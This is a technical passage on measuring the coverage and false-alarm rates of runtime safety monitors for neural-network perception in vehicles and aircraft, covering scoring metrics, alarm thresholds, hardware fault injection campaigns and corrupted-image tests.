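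In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate alarm deadline for every scenario. Their monitor watches a controller that plans by optimisation and has no learned parts, but the method would work for a learned one. A simulated one-tenth-scale car drove through 2,000 scenarios of crossing traffic and collided in 316 of them. For each collision, the researchers found the last moment at which braking could still have avoided contact, and counted an alarm only if it came at least 0.1 seconds before that. Such a moment existed after the start of the run in 309 of the collisions.

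The new monitor, which measures how hard the optimiser is working to stay clear of obstacles, warned in time of 213 of the 309 collisions, or 69%. A set of 15 conventional detectors based on distance and speed warned in time of 146, or 47%. Together the two warned in time of 231, or 75%. In each of the other 78 collisions, at least one of them raised an alarm too late, a median of 0.05 seconds after the last chance to brake. If late alarms counted, their combined coverage would have been 100%.

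Coverage also depends on whether the seven collisions with no usable deadline are counted. Leaving them out is fair when comparing monitors, since no alarm could have helped. A developer who wants to predict accidents needs to count them, because people would still have been hit. The new monitor's coverage then falls to 213/316, or 67%.

A timely alarm prevents harm only if the response works. Chahine and colleagues reran the 85 collisions that only the new monitor had caught in time, applying full braking from the moment of the alarm, and the car avoided 82 of them. They have not yet tested braking at moments without an alarm, so some of those collisions may have been avoided more because of braking in general than because of the alarm's timing. Terrosi and colleagues count the monitor as having failed if it detects the obstacle but the car still crashes. The shuttle's developers should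 do the same wherever they can execute the braking. Where they only have recordings, they can count alarms before the deadline and report the success rate of the braking separately.

The monitor's response is hard to test if the monitor is active from the start of a simulated run, because an early false alarm may slow the car so that it never meets the hazard. Terrosi and colleagues avoided this by recording each run without the monitor, then replaying the same actions with emergency braking enabled only in the last two seconds before the crash.

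### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Popov and Strigini studied how to assess a main program paired with a checker (*Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, 2010). Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues credit them with the concept of checker coverage, but object that it treats every output as either a success or a failure (*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, 2022). A pedestrian detector, for example, may find three people out of four, and some misses are more dangerous than others.

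Guerin and colleagues therefore score outcomes. For each input, a safety return *S* adds up how safe the following moments are, and a mission return *M* adds up how much progress the vehicle makes. Three averages over the test inputs describe the monitor:

safety gain = average of [*S*(model with monitor) − *S*(model alone)]

residual hazard = average of [*S*(perfect model) − *S*(model with monitor)]

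availability cost = average of [*M*(model alone) − *M*(model with monitor)]

Safety gain plus residual hazard equals the hazard of the unmonitored model. In the simplest scoring, *S* is 0 when the model is wrong and the monitor stays silent, and 1 otherwise, while *M* is 0 when the model is right and the monitor intervenes, and 1 otherwise. Safety gain is then the share of all inputs that are dangerous and rejected, and the link to coverage is:

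coverage = safety gain ÷ (safety gain + residual hazard)

false alarm rate = availability cost ÷ share of inputs the model handles correctly

In a hypothetical test of 10,000 images, the network makes a hazardous error on 400. The monitor rejects 300 of those 400 images and 480 of the 9,600 safe ones.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 300 / 400 | 75% |
| Safety gain | 300 / 10,000 | 0.03 |
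| Residual hazard | 100 / 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Availability cost | 480 / 10,000 | 0.048 |
| False alarm rate per safe image | 480 / 9,600 | 5% |
| Share of alarms that are justified | 300 / 780 | 38% |
| Share of accepted images that are safe | 9,120 / 9,220 | 98.9% |
| Accuracy | (300 + 9,120) / 10,000 | 94.2% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise this monitor with either the 98.9% or the 94.2% figure, even though it misses a quarter of the dangerous images. Accuracy is the worst choice, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 96%.

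Another advantage of coverage as a headline figure is that it does not depend on the proportion of dangerous images in the test, as long as their kinds stay the same. If the testers had collected ten times as many dangerous images of the same kinds, 4,000 out of 10,000, the same monitor would reject 3,000 of them. Its safety gain would rise from 0.03 to 0.3, but its coverage would still be 75%. Unlike coverage, residual hazard also reflects how often the network fails, provided that the images occur as often in the test as in real use.

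The scoring can also be based on accidents, which may change the result substantially. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with a learned pedestrian detector, an emergency brake, and a monitor that checked image contrast and the consistency of detections between frames. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in 53 runs, most of them with artificial disturbances such as smoke, rain or missing pixels. When they scored errors in individual images, the safety gain was 0.187 and the residual hazard 0.060, which corresponds to coverage of 76%. When they scored accidents, both were 0.075, so the monitor had prevented half of the accidents.

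The availability cost rose from 0.065 to 0.8 because a single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. Alarms that were rare among images therefore eliminated 80% of the driving. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) later used the same three measures to evaluate another driving monitor.

### The alarm threshold and its price

Most monitors calculate a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Moving the threshold changes both coverage and the false alarm rate, so neither figure is very informative without the other.

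An experiment by Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, shows how wide the range can be. They monitored robots that had learned from demonstrations to do tasks such as stacking blocks and folding a rope. They used two signals, one measuring how unfamiliar the camera images were and the other how uncertain the robot's planned actions were. They tested raising the alarm only when both signals crossed their thresholds and raising it when either did, with three ways of setting the thresholds. Failure here means an unfinished task, which need not be hazardous.

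| Alarm rule | Threshold method | Failed runs detected | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Constant | 59% | 13% |
| Both signals | Band around successful runs | 72% | 16% |
| Both signals | Set separately for each moment | 91% | 35% |
| Either signal | Constant | 93% | 57% |
| Either signal | Band around successful runs | 98% | 82% |
| Either signal | Set separately for each moment | 100% | 95% |

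The same two signals can therefore support coverage claims from 59% to 100%. The 100% figure is nearly worthless because a monitor that reaches it also stops 19 out of 20 successful runs.

Researchers often fix the false alarm rate and report the detection rate at that setting. Ferreira and colleagues list one such measure, the share of invalid inputs detected when the monitor accepts 95% of valid ones. This is coverage at a false alarm rate of 5% per input. They also list the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms. That area summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it does not give the coverage of a monitor that will run at only one.

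Zimmermann and colleagues' failure predictor compares the internal values of a person detector with those of a large general-purpose vision model, and rejects an image when the two disagree. They tested it at a 5% false alarm rate per image. The detector found 64.3% of the people in the full set of 2,693 everyday photographs, and 84.5% of the people in the photographs the predictor accepted.

The 84.5% is the share of people the detector found in the images the predictor accepted. It is not the predictor's coverage, but it gives a lower bound on it. The detector missed 35.7% of all the people and 15.5% of those in accepted images. The people missed in accepted images are therefore at most 15.5% of all the people, so at least 1 − 15.5/35.7, or 57%, of the missed people were in images the predictor rejected. The true share could be a good deal higher, depending on how many people the rejected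 images contained.

On photographs of rain, snow and fog, the detector's figure rose from 66.1% to 71.4%, which guarantees coverage of only 16%. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the threshold they had set on ordinary validation images, so the false alarm rate in bad weather may not have been 5%.

A false-alarm rate of 5% per image would also be far too high for the shuttle, because at ten images per second it means 1,800 false alarms an hour. These would tend to come in clusters. Requiring several flagged images in a row would remove some of them, but waiting for the extra images would use up part of the half second available. The developers should state false alarms per hour of driving, measured with the same threshold and the same rule for combining images used to measure coverage.

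### Three monitors on a runway detector

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) use these measures in a comparison for aircraft landing. They trained a small neural network to find the runway in images from an approaching aircraft, then tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in its training data. An image counted as a failure if the network missed the runway or marked one where there was none. The required overlap between the marked and actual runway was 0.7, stricter than the usual 0.5. The network failed on 20.2% of the images by this standard.

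They then added three monitors:

- The operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within the approach for which the network was designed.
- The image monitor rejects images whose brightness, colour saturation, entropy or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training data.
- The model monitor rejects detections whose internal values lie outside the ranges that correct detections produced in training.

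The last two columns below follow from the published figures by the divisions given above.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Coverage | False alarm rate per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Model | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
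| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, since their combined safety gain is not far below the sum of their separate gains. They also state that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use.

The monitors look worse on coverage. A device that rejected images at random would have coverage equal to its false alarm rate, and the operating-conditions and image monitors do only slightly better. Only the model monitor clearly rejects the network's errors more often than its correct outputs. Together, the three monitors reject 41% of the images and reach 48% coverage, while random rejection at the same rate would reach 41%.

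The team also tested the image and model monitors on 15 corrupted copies of the test set, using blur, fog, noise and changes in brightness at three strengths. In five of the copies the image monitor rejected every image, which gives 100% coverage and a 100% false alarm rate. That may be acceptable in heavy noise, where the network failed on 82% of the images, but a simple switch triggered by the noise level would do as well. Under the same noise the model monitor caught only 6% of the failures and rejected 46% of the images the network had handled correctly. One likely reason is that the model monitor examines detections, and there are none when the network finds no runway.

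### Scores that favour early alarms

Some researchers give more credit for earlier alarms instead of setting a deadline. Römer and colleagues point out that a monitor could achieve high accuracy by waiting until the end of a run, when the outcome is obvious, or perfect speed by raising an alarm at the start of every run. Their timestep-wise accuracy metric scores a detected failure as 1 minus the fraction of the maximum run length that had passed when the monitor raised the alarm.

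Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, use a version that weights failed and successful runs equally:

score = ½ × [average over failed runs of (1 − *t*/*T*) + share of successful runs without a false alarm]

Here *t* is the time of the first alarm and *T* the length of the run, and a missed failure contributes zero. On one set of simulated robot tasks, Römer and colleagues' monitor had a higher balanced accuracy than ReAP, 0.808 against 0.770. But its first alarm came on average 81% of the way through the run, against 33% for ReAP, counting each missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run. With alarm time included in the score, ReAP did better, 0.701 against 0.559.

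The detection rates can be calculated from these averages. Römer and colleagues' monitor detected about 69% of failures and raised false alarms in 7% of successful runs, while ReAP detected about 81% and raised false alarms in 27%. Römer and colleagues' monitor had the better balanced accuracy but the lower coverage, so a safety file needs both rates as well as any combined score.

Time-weighted scores are useful for comparing designs, but they measure how early an alarm comes relative to the length of the run, not the moment of harm. If a robot drops a glass 30% of the way through a task, an alarm at 35% still earns a credit of 0.65. The shuttle's passengers and the people in front of it gain little if an alarm comes ten seconds before the deadline instead of two.

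A late alarm can still have some value. In the earlier example of an alarm at 2 metres, braking slows the shuttle from 4 to about 3.2 metres per second before it hits the person. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) gives late detection its own failure rate, set in its experiments at twice the rate after timely detection. The shuttle's developers could likewise report timely, late and missing alarms as three shares, and count only the timely ones as coverage.

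### From coverage to an accident rate

Terrosi and colleagues describe the basic use of coverage: multiply the rate of hazardous situations by 1 minus coverage to get the rate of accidents. Their own tests left out accidents that the monitor itself causes, though they note that hard braking can lead to a collision from behind. Adding these gives:

accident rate = hazardous failure rate × (1 − coverage) + false intervention rate × probability that a false intervention causes harm

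Coverage must use the same unit as the hazardous failure rate, so if the rate counts encounters per hour, coverage must be per encounter. The formula treats every hazardous failure that the monitor does not handle as an accident, which overstates the risk if some of the people in danger would have jumped clear.

Suppose the shuttle's network fails hazardously 100 times per million hours, as in the earlier example, and the monitor's coverage is 90%, so ten failures per million hours get through. The monitor also stops the shuttle unnecessarily once every ten hours, and one such stop in 100,000 injures somebody, perhaps a standing passenger. That adds one accident, for a total of 11 per million hours.

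The developers now lower the threshold. Coverage rises to 95%, but false stops rise to one per hour. Five failures get through and false stops cause ten accidents, so the total rises to 15. The extra five points of coverage would be worthwhile only if they added fewer than one false stop every two hours. If the injuries differ in severity, such as a passenger's bruised arm and a pedestrian's death, the developers must also weight them.

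False interventions can be far more harmful when stopping is not a safe state. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for a drone that has to make an emergency landing in a city. Judged by whether it rejected dangerous landing zones, the monitor removed about four fifths of the hazard (safety gain 0.805, residual hazard 0.195). Judged by where the drone would actually have landed, it removed only about a third (safety gain 0.108, residual hazard 0.212). If the monitor rejects a good zone, the drone may have no safe alternative, in which case it stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

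## Measuring detection of hardware faults by injecting them into a neural network

A developer can flip a bit in the shuttle's network to test whether a monitor notices, without waiting for a real fault. This is called fault injection, which means deliberately introducing faults into a system to observe their effects and whether anything detects them. It suits hardware faults because engineers know fairly well how a broken circuit changes a stored number, and can make the same change themselves.

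The Bureau of Indian Standards document covers this subject briefly in clause 9.4.4. It reports that deep neural networks have low vulnerability to soft errors, which are errors caused by a temporary disturbance that leaves the circuit undamaged. It suggests altering individual weights as a proxy for hardware faults and evaluating what fraction of the failures leads to safe behaviour. That fraction measures the network's tolerance of faults, not the monitor's coverage. No standard's table gives coverage for a monitor that receives only the network's output, so developers have to measure it by running the monitor during the injections and counting its alarms.

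### Choosing the fault, the place and the level

The two usual fault models are the transient bit flip and the permanent stuck-at fault. A neutron or electrical noise can flip a bit without damaging the circuit, so the error lasts only until the program next writes to that bit. A stuck-at fault holds a bit at 0 or 1 whatever the program writes, and has no effect while the correct value is the same.

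How long the error lasts matters as much as its size. An activation lasts only until the next image, so a flip there usually spoils only one image of an encounter. A flip in a stored weight lasts until someone reloads the network, so the network may miss the same person in every image. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) kept each weight fault in place for a whole pass through the test images but drew a new activation fault for every image. The shuttle's developers should also replay whole encounters, since they need coverage per encounter.

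The effect depends heavily on which bit flips. A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its magnitude and 23 mantissa bits that hold its digits. If a weight is 0.5, flipping the last mantissa bit changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the top exponent bit turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸, which dominates everything the later layers compute. In *SENTRY*, Bhaduri, Taheri and colleagues (2026) flipped random weight bits in two small vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. About 3% of the flips caused a failure, defined as a marked drop in accuracy over a set of test images, and more than 92% of the failures were outright collapses.

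Faults can also occur in the registers of the chip that does the arithmetic. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, simulated a chip built around a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add units that pass numbers to their neighbours, and flipped random register bits at random moments. In a three-layer network that reads handwritten digits, flips in the 32-bit accumulators, which add up partial results, changed the classification up to about 25% of the time. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, the figure was about 2.5% on the same digits and up to 30% on colour photographs, which it classified less accurately even without faults. Flips in the array's 8-bit registers hardly ever changed a classification.

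Whether vulnerability is "low" depends on the register, the network and the task. Jonckers and colleagues did not run a monitor, but their results show which registers most of the dangerous faults will come from. A monitor's coverage will depend mostly on how well it detects faults in those registers.

The campaign should leave out faults that other protection already removes. An error-correcting code stores extra bits with each word of memory and corrects any single flipped bit. If the shuttle's memory has one, single flips in stored weights never reach the network, so a monitor's ability to detect them is irrelevant. The developers should then inject multi-bit flips, which such codes typically cannot correct, and flips in unprotected registers.

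Engineers can inject at several levels, from the program down to the physical chip:

| Level | What the engineer disturbs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software framework | Weights or activations in a program such as PyTorch | Ignores how the chip carries out the arithmetic |
| Instruction | The values that processor instructions read and write | Reaches schedulers and other hidden circuits only by imitation |
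| Circuit description | Simulated registers, wires or logic gates | Slow, and often limited to one part of the chip |
| Particle beam | The real chip, under neutrons | Does not reveal where the fault struck |

Software injection is the easiest method to start with. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (Gräfe, Sha and colleagues, 2023) describes PyTorchALFI, a tool that reads the choices above from a configuration file: weights or activations, which layers, which bits, how many faults occur at once and how long each lasts. It draws and stores all the faults before the run, so the shuttle's developers can test two candidate monitors on the same faults. It can also run fault-free, faulty and protected copies of the network side by side.

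### How many faults to inject

Injecting every possible fault is rarely practical. Bhaduri and colleagues' smaller transformer has about 177 million weight bits, and at ten seconds per test, flipping each one in turn would take 56 years. Researchers therefore inject a random sample. The usual formula for its size comes from *Statistical Fault Injection*, a 2009 paper on integrated circuits:

*n* = *N* ÷ [1 + *e*² × (*N* − 1) ÷ (*t*² × *p* × (1 − *p*))]

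Here *N* is the number of possible faults, *e* is the acceptable margin of error, and *t* is a constant set by the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). *p* is the expected share of faults that cause a failure. Setting *p* to 0.5 gives the largest sample, so it is the cautious choice when the share is unknown.

For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, *t*² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *e*² is 3.8416 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,604. When *N* is in the millions, the formula gives almost exactly that number, so about 9,600 injections are enough however large the network is. Raising the confidence to 99% less than doubles the number of injections; Bhaduri and colleagues needed 16,538. Narrowing the margin to a tenth of its width requires nearly a hundred times as many.

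One sample of this kind gives only an overall figure and cannot identify the weakest layer or bit, as Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) show in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*. In ResNet-20, an image classifier with 268,000 weights, a network-wide sample of 16,625 faults puts only 27 in the first layer. Sampling every bit position in every layer separately takes 4.9 million injections with *p* at 0.5. By estimating a lower *p* for bits that barely change a weight, they cut this to 207,837. They then checked the method by injecting all 17.2 million possible stuck-at faults in the weights, which took 37 days, and found that the sample had given precise estimates.

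### Sorting the outcomes and finding the denominator

After each injection, the developers compare the faulty run with a fault-free run on the same input. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, use a classification that most of this research shares in some form. With one class added for safety, the outcomes are:

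- **Masked:** the output is unchanged.
- **Detected error:** the program crashes or hangs, so the failure is obvious without a monitor. Geissler and colleagues also include runs that produce infinities or undefined values.
- **Tolerable silent data corruption:** the numbers change without any warning, but the network still finds the same objects.
- **Critical silent data corruption:** the network loses, invents or misclassifies an object, again without warning.
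- **Hazardous silent data corruption:** a critical corruption that is also a hazardous failure.

To identify the hazardous corruptions in a traffic-camera test, Geissler and colleagues sorted the classes into vulnerable road users, other road users and background. They counted a mistake as safety-critical if it moved an object into a less vulnerable group, such as a pedestrian classified as background. Mistaking a car for a truck did not count. This rule ignores distance and speed, so the shuttle's developers would do better to apply the definition of a hazardous failure they use in the rest of the coverage estimate.

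Suppose they inject 100,000 faults, with these invented results:

| Outcome | Injections |
|---|---|
| Masked | 96,000 |
| Crash, hang or undefined output | 1,000 |
| Silent corruption, not hazardous | 2,600 |
| Hazardous silent corruption, detected in time | 360 |
| Hazardous silent corruption, not detected in time | 40 |

The monitor detected 360 of the 400 hazardous silent corruptions, a coverage of 90%. Of all 100,000 injections, 99.96% were either harmless or detected, and only 40 were hazardous and undetected. The 99.96% mostly reflects the network's own tolerance of faults, since it would be 99.6% even with the monitor switched off.

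The shuttle's undetected share, 0.04% of injections, also depends on which bits the developers chose to flip. Geissler and colleagues found that silent corruptions became about four times as common when they injected faults only into sign and exponent bits, because flipping mantissa bits had no effect. The same restriction would raise the shuttle's undetected share to roughly 0.14%, but coverage would still be 90%.

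The analyst also has to decide how to count the crashes. A computer that freezes while the shuttle is moving is dangerous, even though the failure is easy to detect. If a watchdog timer, which stops the vehicle when the computer no longer responds, catches all 1,000 crashes, then the watchdog and monitor together cover 1,360 of 1,400 hazardous failures, or 97%. That figure is fair for the pair but would be misleading for the monitor alone, which still misses one silent corruption in ten.

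The choice of denominator also changes how many injections the developers need. The 9,600 gives a one-point margin on shares of all injections, but coverage is a share of the hazardous ones. At 0.4%, a campaign of 9,600 would produce about 38 hazardous corruptions, and the margin on a coverage of 90% would be:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 38) = 0.095, or nearly ten percentage points

With 400 hazardous corruptions, the margin of error on the coverage estimate is about three percentage points. To reduce it to one point, the developers would need about 3,460 hazardous corruptions, which would take about 860,000 injections. A paper that reports coverage should therefore state both the number of hazardous corruptions observed and the number of faults injected.

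Better sampling can reduce the number of injections needed. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the same bit flip affects different values differently. For example, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into an enormous number but turns 3 into almost zero. The method groups a layer's values into intervals in which a given flip has a similar effect, and injects more faults where values are common and the outcome is hard to predict. It then weights each interval by its frequency, so the result still describes the whole population of faults. It needed up to 72 times fewer injections than an earlier statistical method, and 45 times fewer on average for activation faults.

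*ISimDL* (Colucci, Steininger and Shafique, 2023) instead targets the faults most likely to cause errors. Within fewer than 100 injections, up to 60% of the chosen faults were critical, and the method was up to 15 times as precise as uniform sampling. It finds critical faults quickly, but a coverage figure calculated directly from such a sample would be biased. The sample overrepresents faults with dramatic effects, which many monitors detect most easily. The developers would have to give less weight to faults that were more likely to be selected.

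### Range checks, duplicated execution and checksums

A monitor that compares the network's output with laser scanner data can detect some of these faults after they have caused errors in the output. Other checks test for errors within the network's computation.

An activation range check looks for huge values, which dangerous bit flips usually produce. The developers run the fault-free network on many images and record the smallest and largest activation in each layer. On the road, the check raises an alarm when a value falls outside these limits, and it can replace that value with the nearest limit or with zero.

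Geissler and colleagues built part of a safety case on this idea in 2021. They took their limits from 143,000 training images and confirmed that fault-free test images never exceeded them. They then injected one random flip per image into three image classifiers, in ten rounds of 10,000 injections. The detection rates below are the share of silent misclassifications in which the check fired. This is coverage in the sense used here, except that most of the misclassifications would not be hazardous. Justified alarms are those that coincided with a misclassification.

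| Network | Weight faults detected | Justified alarms | Activation faults detected | Justified alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 100% | 98.0% |
| VGG-16 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% | 82.0% |
| AlexNet | 98.9% | 100% | 99.4% | 91.3% |

For ResNet-50, about 1.8% of the weight faults caused a silent misclassification, so the 99.7% figure is based on roughly 1,800 events, which is still a reasonable number. The unjustified alarms all came from real faults that did not change the answer, so they would cause the shuttle to stop only rarely.

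These results are so good because the faults were easy to detect. In all three networks, flips of the top exponent bit caused more than 99% of the silent misclassifications from weight faults. Geissler and colleagues limit their conclusions to number formats with eight exponent bits, so a developer whose chip uses 8-bit integers, as many newer chips do, cannot assume the same detection rate. Flipping a bit in such an integer changes it by at most 128, so the result can still look normal. In Jonckers and colleagues' chip, large errors do arise in the 32-bit accumulators, but the next stage clips the result to 8 bits, and a range check placed after that stage would receive a value no higher than the normal maximum.

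Duplicated execution can detect errors of any size because the hardware performs the same calculation twice and compares the results bit by bit. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) describes a satellite chip whose grid of processing units can split into two halves that do this. The halves run one clock cycle apart, so a single disturbance is less likely to affect both in the same way. If their results differ, the chip recalculates that part of the layer. Error-correcting codes protect the data on its way to and from memory. The chip also has three copies of the small controller that directs the work, and it takes a majority vote of their outputs.

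The team simulated the chip at the level of logic gates, which is close to what a factory would build, and injected 100,000 faults in each scenario. Without protection, 6.5% to 7.6% of the faults produced a wrong result. Duplication reduced this by about 96%, to between 0.20% and 0.25%, and the chip corrected every error it detected. Most of the remaining failures came from faults in the protection itself, specifically the voting circuits and the error-correction logic. The rest were hangs, which a watchdog could catch.

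The 96% cannot be used directly as coverage because it compares two different chips. The protected chip is 15% larger and, in this mode, takes about 1.9 times as long over a typical layer. If faults arrive in proportion to area and time, it has about 2.2 times as many per layer, and the reduction in wrong results per layer is nearer 93%. The count also includes every wrong number, whether or not it would have caused a network to miss a pedestrian. Duplication cuts throughput by 48% and energy efficiency by 53%.

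Checksums cost less because they use a property of matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a network's work. If *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, the column totals of *C* must equal the column totals of *A* multiplied by *B*. For example:

- *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), with column totals (4, 6).
- *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), with column totals (62, 72).
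- Multiplying (4, 6) by *B* also gives (62, 72), so the check passes.

If a flipped bit turns the 43 into 107, the first column of *C* adds up to 126 instead of 62, and the check detects the error. For large matrices, the extra work is small compared with the multiplication. Engineers call this algorithm-based fault tolerance. With floating-point numbers, the check must allow for rounding, so it misses errors smaller than that allowance.

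Duplication and checksums can both miss a fault that occurs before the calculation begins. If a weight in memory changes before then, both halves of Tedeschi and colleagues' chip receive the same wrong weight and produce the same wrong answer, so the design also needs error-correcting codes. A checksum computed from the corrupted weights will pass too, although one that the developers computed in advance from the original weights would reveal the change. The campaign should inject faults both before and during the calculation, because a check may detect nearly all of one kind and none of the other.

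### How much the injection level changes the result

Most published detection rates, including those for the range check, come from flipping single bits in software. To test how realistic this is, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues exposed graphics processors to neutron beams for the equivalent of more than 380,000 years of operation on the ground. For YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, the rate of wrong detections in the beam was close to nine times the rate estimated from single-bit flips.

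The reason is that these processors run calculations in groups of 32 threads, and one fault in the shared scheduling circuits can corrupt a whole group. When the researchers imitated this by replacing a whole group's results with random values or zeros, the simulated rate came very close to the rate measured in the beam. They injected faults only for images that had produced critical errors in the beam, so the two tests used different mixes of images. Error-correcting memory cut the overall error rate by a factor of ten but did not remove the critical errors that came from unprotected parts of the processor.

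The kind of fault affects coverage more than the fault rate does. A range check cannot detect 32 results that have turned to zero, because zero is normally within the limits. If such faults caused one in five hazardous corruptions and the check missed them all, a coverage measured at 99.7% with single bit flips would actually be about 80%.

A second comparison found that the choice of injection level can reverse a design decision. Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions*, tested three image classifiers with and without protections that limit activations. At most 10% of faults changed a classification when they altered weights in software, compared with up to 31% when they injected stuck-at faults at the instruction level. Up to 47.5% of the register faults crashed or hung the program, which software injection never did. In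 ResNet18, the software results suggested that the protections made hardly any difference, but the instruction-level results showed that two of the three protections increased the share of wrong classifications. Part of the gap arises because a stuck register corrupts many operations, as it would in real hardware, whereas a flipped weight corrupts one number.

Much of this research gives little attention to control circuits. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) cites a review of 139 papers that found hangs, crashes and the control parts of accelerators understudied. It also cites a review that found that software injection cannot reveal some failures of program flow. Tedeschi and colleagues' results suggest that this gap also matters for silent failures. When they injected 100,000 bit flips into an unprotected controller, the faults that had any effect mostly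 caused wrong results, not hangs. For instance, a corrupted counter can make the chip skip part of a calculation and finish early, which a watchdog would not detect.

Speed used to be a reason to inject faults only in software. Esposito and colleagues' instruction-level campaign took 96 hours and their software campaign about three, though on different machines. That reason is now weaker for systolic arrays. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) runs a network in ordinary software and simulates the circuit only for the small block of arithmetic where the fault occurs. Nearly 42 million faults were injected across ten networks using this method and software injection. The method was on average only 6% slower than software injection, and it was 569 times as fast as simulating the whole chip. It also shows one register flip spreading to several outputs. It covers only the grid of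 arithmetic units, so memory and the main controller need separate tests.

The shuttle's developers could reasonably search widely with software injection, then repeat a sample of the injections at the circuit or instruction level with the monitor running. If the two coverage figures disagree, they should use the one from the more realistic level. Finally, they can check the result with a beam test, since calculating coverage requires only the outputs and the alarms. But Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues saw fewer than one error per 1,000 runs in their experiments, so hazardous corruptions will accumulate slowly.

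### Why a healthy network's mistakes are missing

All these campaigns compare each faulty run with the same network's fault-free run. Geissler and colleagues counted only images that the fault-free network had classified correctly. Tonetto and colleagues compared each result with the fault-free classification, whether or not that classification was correct. If the shuttle's fault-free network misses a woman in a wheelchair and misses her again with a flipped bit, the fault counts as masked, even though the shuttle would hit her in both runs.

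This is the correct way to isolate the effect of broken hardware, but the resulting coverage does not measure detection of a network's own errors when the hardware is working. The internal checks cannot help with those errors, because the activations may be within their usual limits, and the duplicate calculation and the checksum only confirm that the arithmetic was correct.

The laser comparison can detect objects missed because of a hardware fault and objects missed by a fault-free network, but perhaps not equally often. A flipped exponent bit tends to corrupt the whole output, so the network may miss every object in view at once, which gives the comparison many chances to detect the error. A network running without hardware faults is more likely to miss a single object, such as a pedestrian in a dark coat at the edge of the road. Even a monitor that detects 99% of injected hardware faults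 therefore needs a separate test on the network's own mistakes, which are far more common.

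## Testing monitors on corrupted inputs, mutated models and synthetic failures

The network's own mistakes are more common than hardware faults, but hazardous ones are still rare. At the assumed rate of one hazardous failure per 10,000 hours of driving, the shuttle's developers would need four million hours to collect 400 failures, the number that gave a three-point margin in the hardware campaign. They therefore cause failures deliberately. They can corrupt the input, choose inputs unlike the training data, damage the model or its training, or render synthetic scenes.

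Developers calculate coverage the same way for each method. They run the network on the altered cases, keep only those in which it fails hazardously, and count how many of these failures the monitor detects in time. They can easily forget to discard the other cases. If they add fog to 1,000 images and the network still finds every person in 700 of them, any alarms on those 700 are false alarms and don't count towards coverage.

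### Corrupted images and adversarial perturbations

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as heavy compression. Each kind has five strengths, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every photograph. Gaussian noise imitates poor light, motion blur imitates a moving camera, and an algorithm generates a different pattern of fog for each image. The corruptions don't change which objects are in a photograph, so the original labels still apply and nobody has to label the new images.

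Dario and colleagues corrupted their runway images using five of these corruptions at three strengths each. The table below is derived from their published figures for the image monitor and the model monitor. The last row pools all 15 corrupted copies of the test set.

| Test images | Images on which the network fails | Image monitor: coverage | Image monitor: false alarm rate per image | Model monitor: coverage | Model monitor: false alarm rate per image |
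|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Mild fog | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 76% | 79% | 22% | 12% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Mild frosted blur | 27% | 19% | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Heavy frosted blur | 41% | 70% | 73% | 20% | 18% |
| All corrupted copies | 41% | 82% | 71% | 19% | 17% |

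As the fog thickens, the image monitor's coverage rises from 37% to 96%, although the network gets only slightly worse. The false alarm rate rises at nearly the same pace, because the monitor detects fog rather than failures. Its coverage is 57% over the five mild corruptions and 95% over the five heavy ones, compared with 20% on uncorrupted images. A tester could therefore obtain almost any figure in that range by choosing the corruption strength.

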